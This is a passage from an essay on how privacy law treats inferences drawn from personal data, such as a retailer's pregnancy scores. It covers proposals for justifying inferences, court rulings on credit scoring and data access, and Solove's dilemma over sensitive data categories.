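Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right against "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used by a company for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, the company would have to justify three things, written here as questions for Target about its pregnancy scores.

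| What the company must justify | Target's version |
|---|---|
| Why these data are an acceptable basis for the inference | Why may a retailer use grocery purchases to learn about someone's body? |
| Why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this purpose | Why does selling cots require knowing about a pregnancy that the customer hasn't mentioned? |
| Whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable | How many of the women on the list are pregnant? |

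Afterwards, a person could challenge an inference she considered unreasonable. The advance justification is the more important half of the proposal, because Ana can't challenge a score she has never heard of.

A regulator can check the answer to the third question. A shop whose list is wrong about three women in four would struggle to call its method reliable. But if reliability were the only requirement, the shop could meet it by collecting Ana's photos and posts too, which would make matters worse for her. The first two questions are meant to prevent this. They are also much more open to dispute, because they depend on what is acceptable without specifying who decides or by what standard. Nissenbaum's theory could supply a standard, which is whether an inference fits the purposes and norms of its setting.

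Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that other rights could stand in the way. A company may say that its methods are trade secrets or intellectual property, or appeal to its freedom to do business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises. Trade secrets are easier to deal with, because a company can explain its methods to a regulator in confidence, and the shop could tell Ana what it had concluded about her without publishing its formula.

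Freedom of expression is a more serious objection. A journalist who works out from public appearances that a president is ill has drawn a high-risk inference by most standards, and few people would want her to have to justify it to anyone in advance. In the United States, freedom of expression might protect marketers too. Vermont once barred pharmacies from selling records of what individual doctors prescribed, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), partly because it held that creating and sharing information is speech. A duty to justify inferences that applied only to companies scoring people in bulk would exempt the journalist, but it might not survive a similar challenge in the United States.

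The CJEU has since dealt with several of the complaints from 2019. It was then unclear whether inferred facts could count as sensitive data, and whether that depended on the company's intentions or on how reliable the inference was. The court settled the first question in *OT* and largely settled the second in *Meta*.

Two cases on credit scores strengthened people's rights when companies make important decisions about them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, so the GDPR's restrictions on such decisions apply. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation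 of how her data had led to the result. If the explanation would expose trade secrets, the company must give them to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

Neither ruling requires a company to show in advance that an inference is reasonable. But the GDPR does require companies to assess high-risk processing beforehand, though not to show the assessment to the people concerned. Since January 2026, California's regulations have similarly required a risk assessment when a business uses automated processing to infer things such as someone's health from their presence in a sensitive place.

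The Digital Omnibus could also undo some of this progress. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how six Uber drivers used their right of access to find out how the company's systems affected their work, including how the systems matched them with passengers and rated them. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose some of this information. Under the Commission's proposal, an employer could resist such a request by arguing that the worker was seeking evidence for an employment dispute rather than trying to protect their data. A joint draft report by two committees of the European Parliament largely preserves the existing safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

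### Nearly everything or very little

In October 2026, Solove argued that privacy laws have a problem whether or not they recognise inferences. If a law counts data as sensitive whenever someone could infer a sensitive fact from them, it covers nearly everything. A grocery shop would need explicit consent to store a receipt for lotion, and a chatbot company would need it for a question about running. People would soon be agreeing to such requests dozens of times a day without reading them. If a law counts only data that state a sensitive fact, as the leaked European draft would have done, it leaves companies fairly free to infer the sensitive facts people hide. Consent doesn't help with either kind of law, because the notice Ana agreed to can't have described an inference the shop only later discovered it could make.

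The dilemma is most serious for laws that sort data into categories in advance. Washington's act partly avoids it, because a receipt for lotion becomes health data only when the shop uses it to infer something about Ana's health. Until then, the receipt has less protection, and a thief who copies the database or an out-of-state company that buys it can run their own model on it.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum would avoid the dilemma by basing rules on the setting, not on the type of data alone. A rule that bars grocery shops from estimating whether their customers are pregnant would protect Ana without treating every receipt as a medical record. Lawmakers would then have to write separate rules for her bank, her employer and the company that runs her chatbot.
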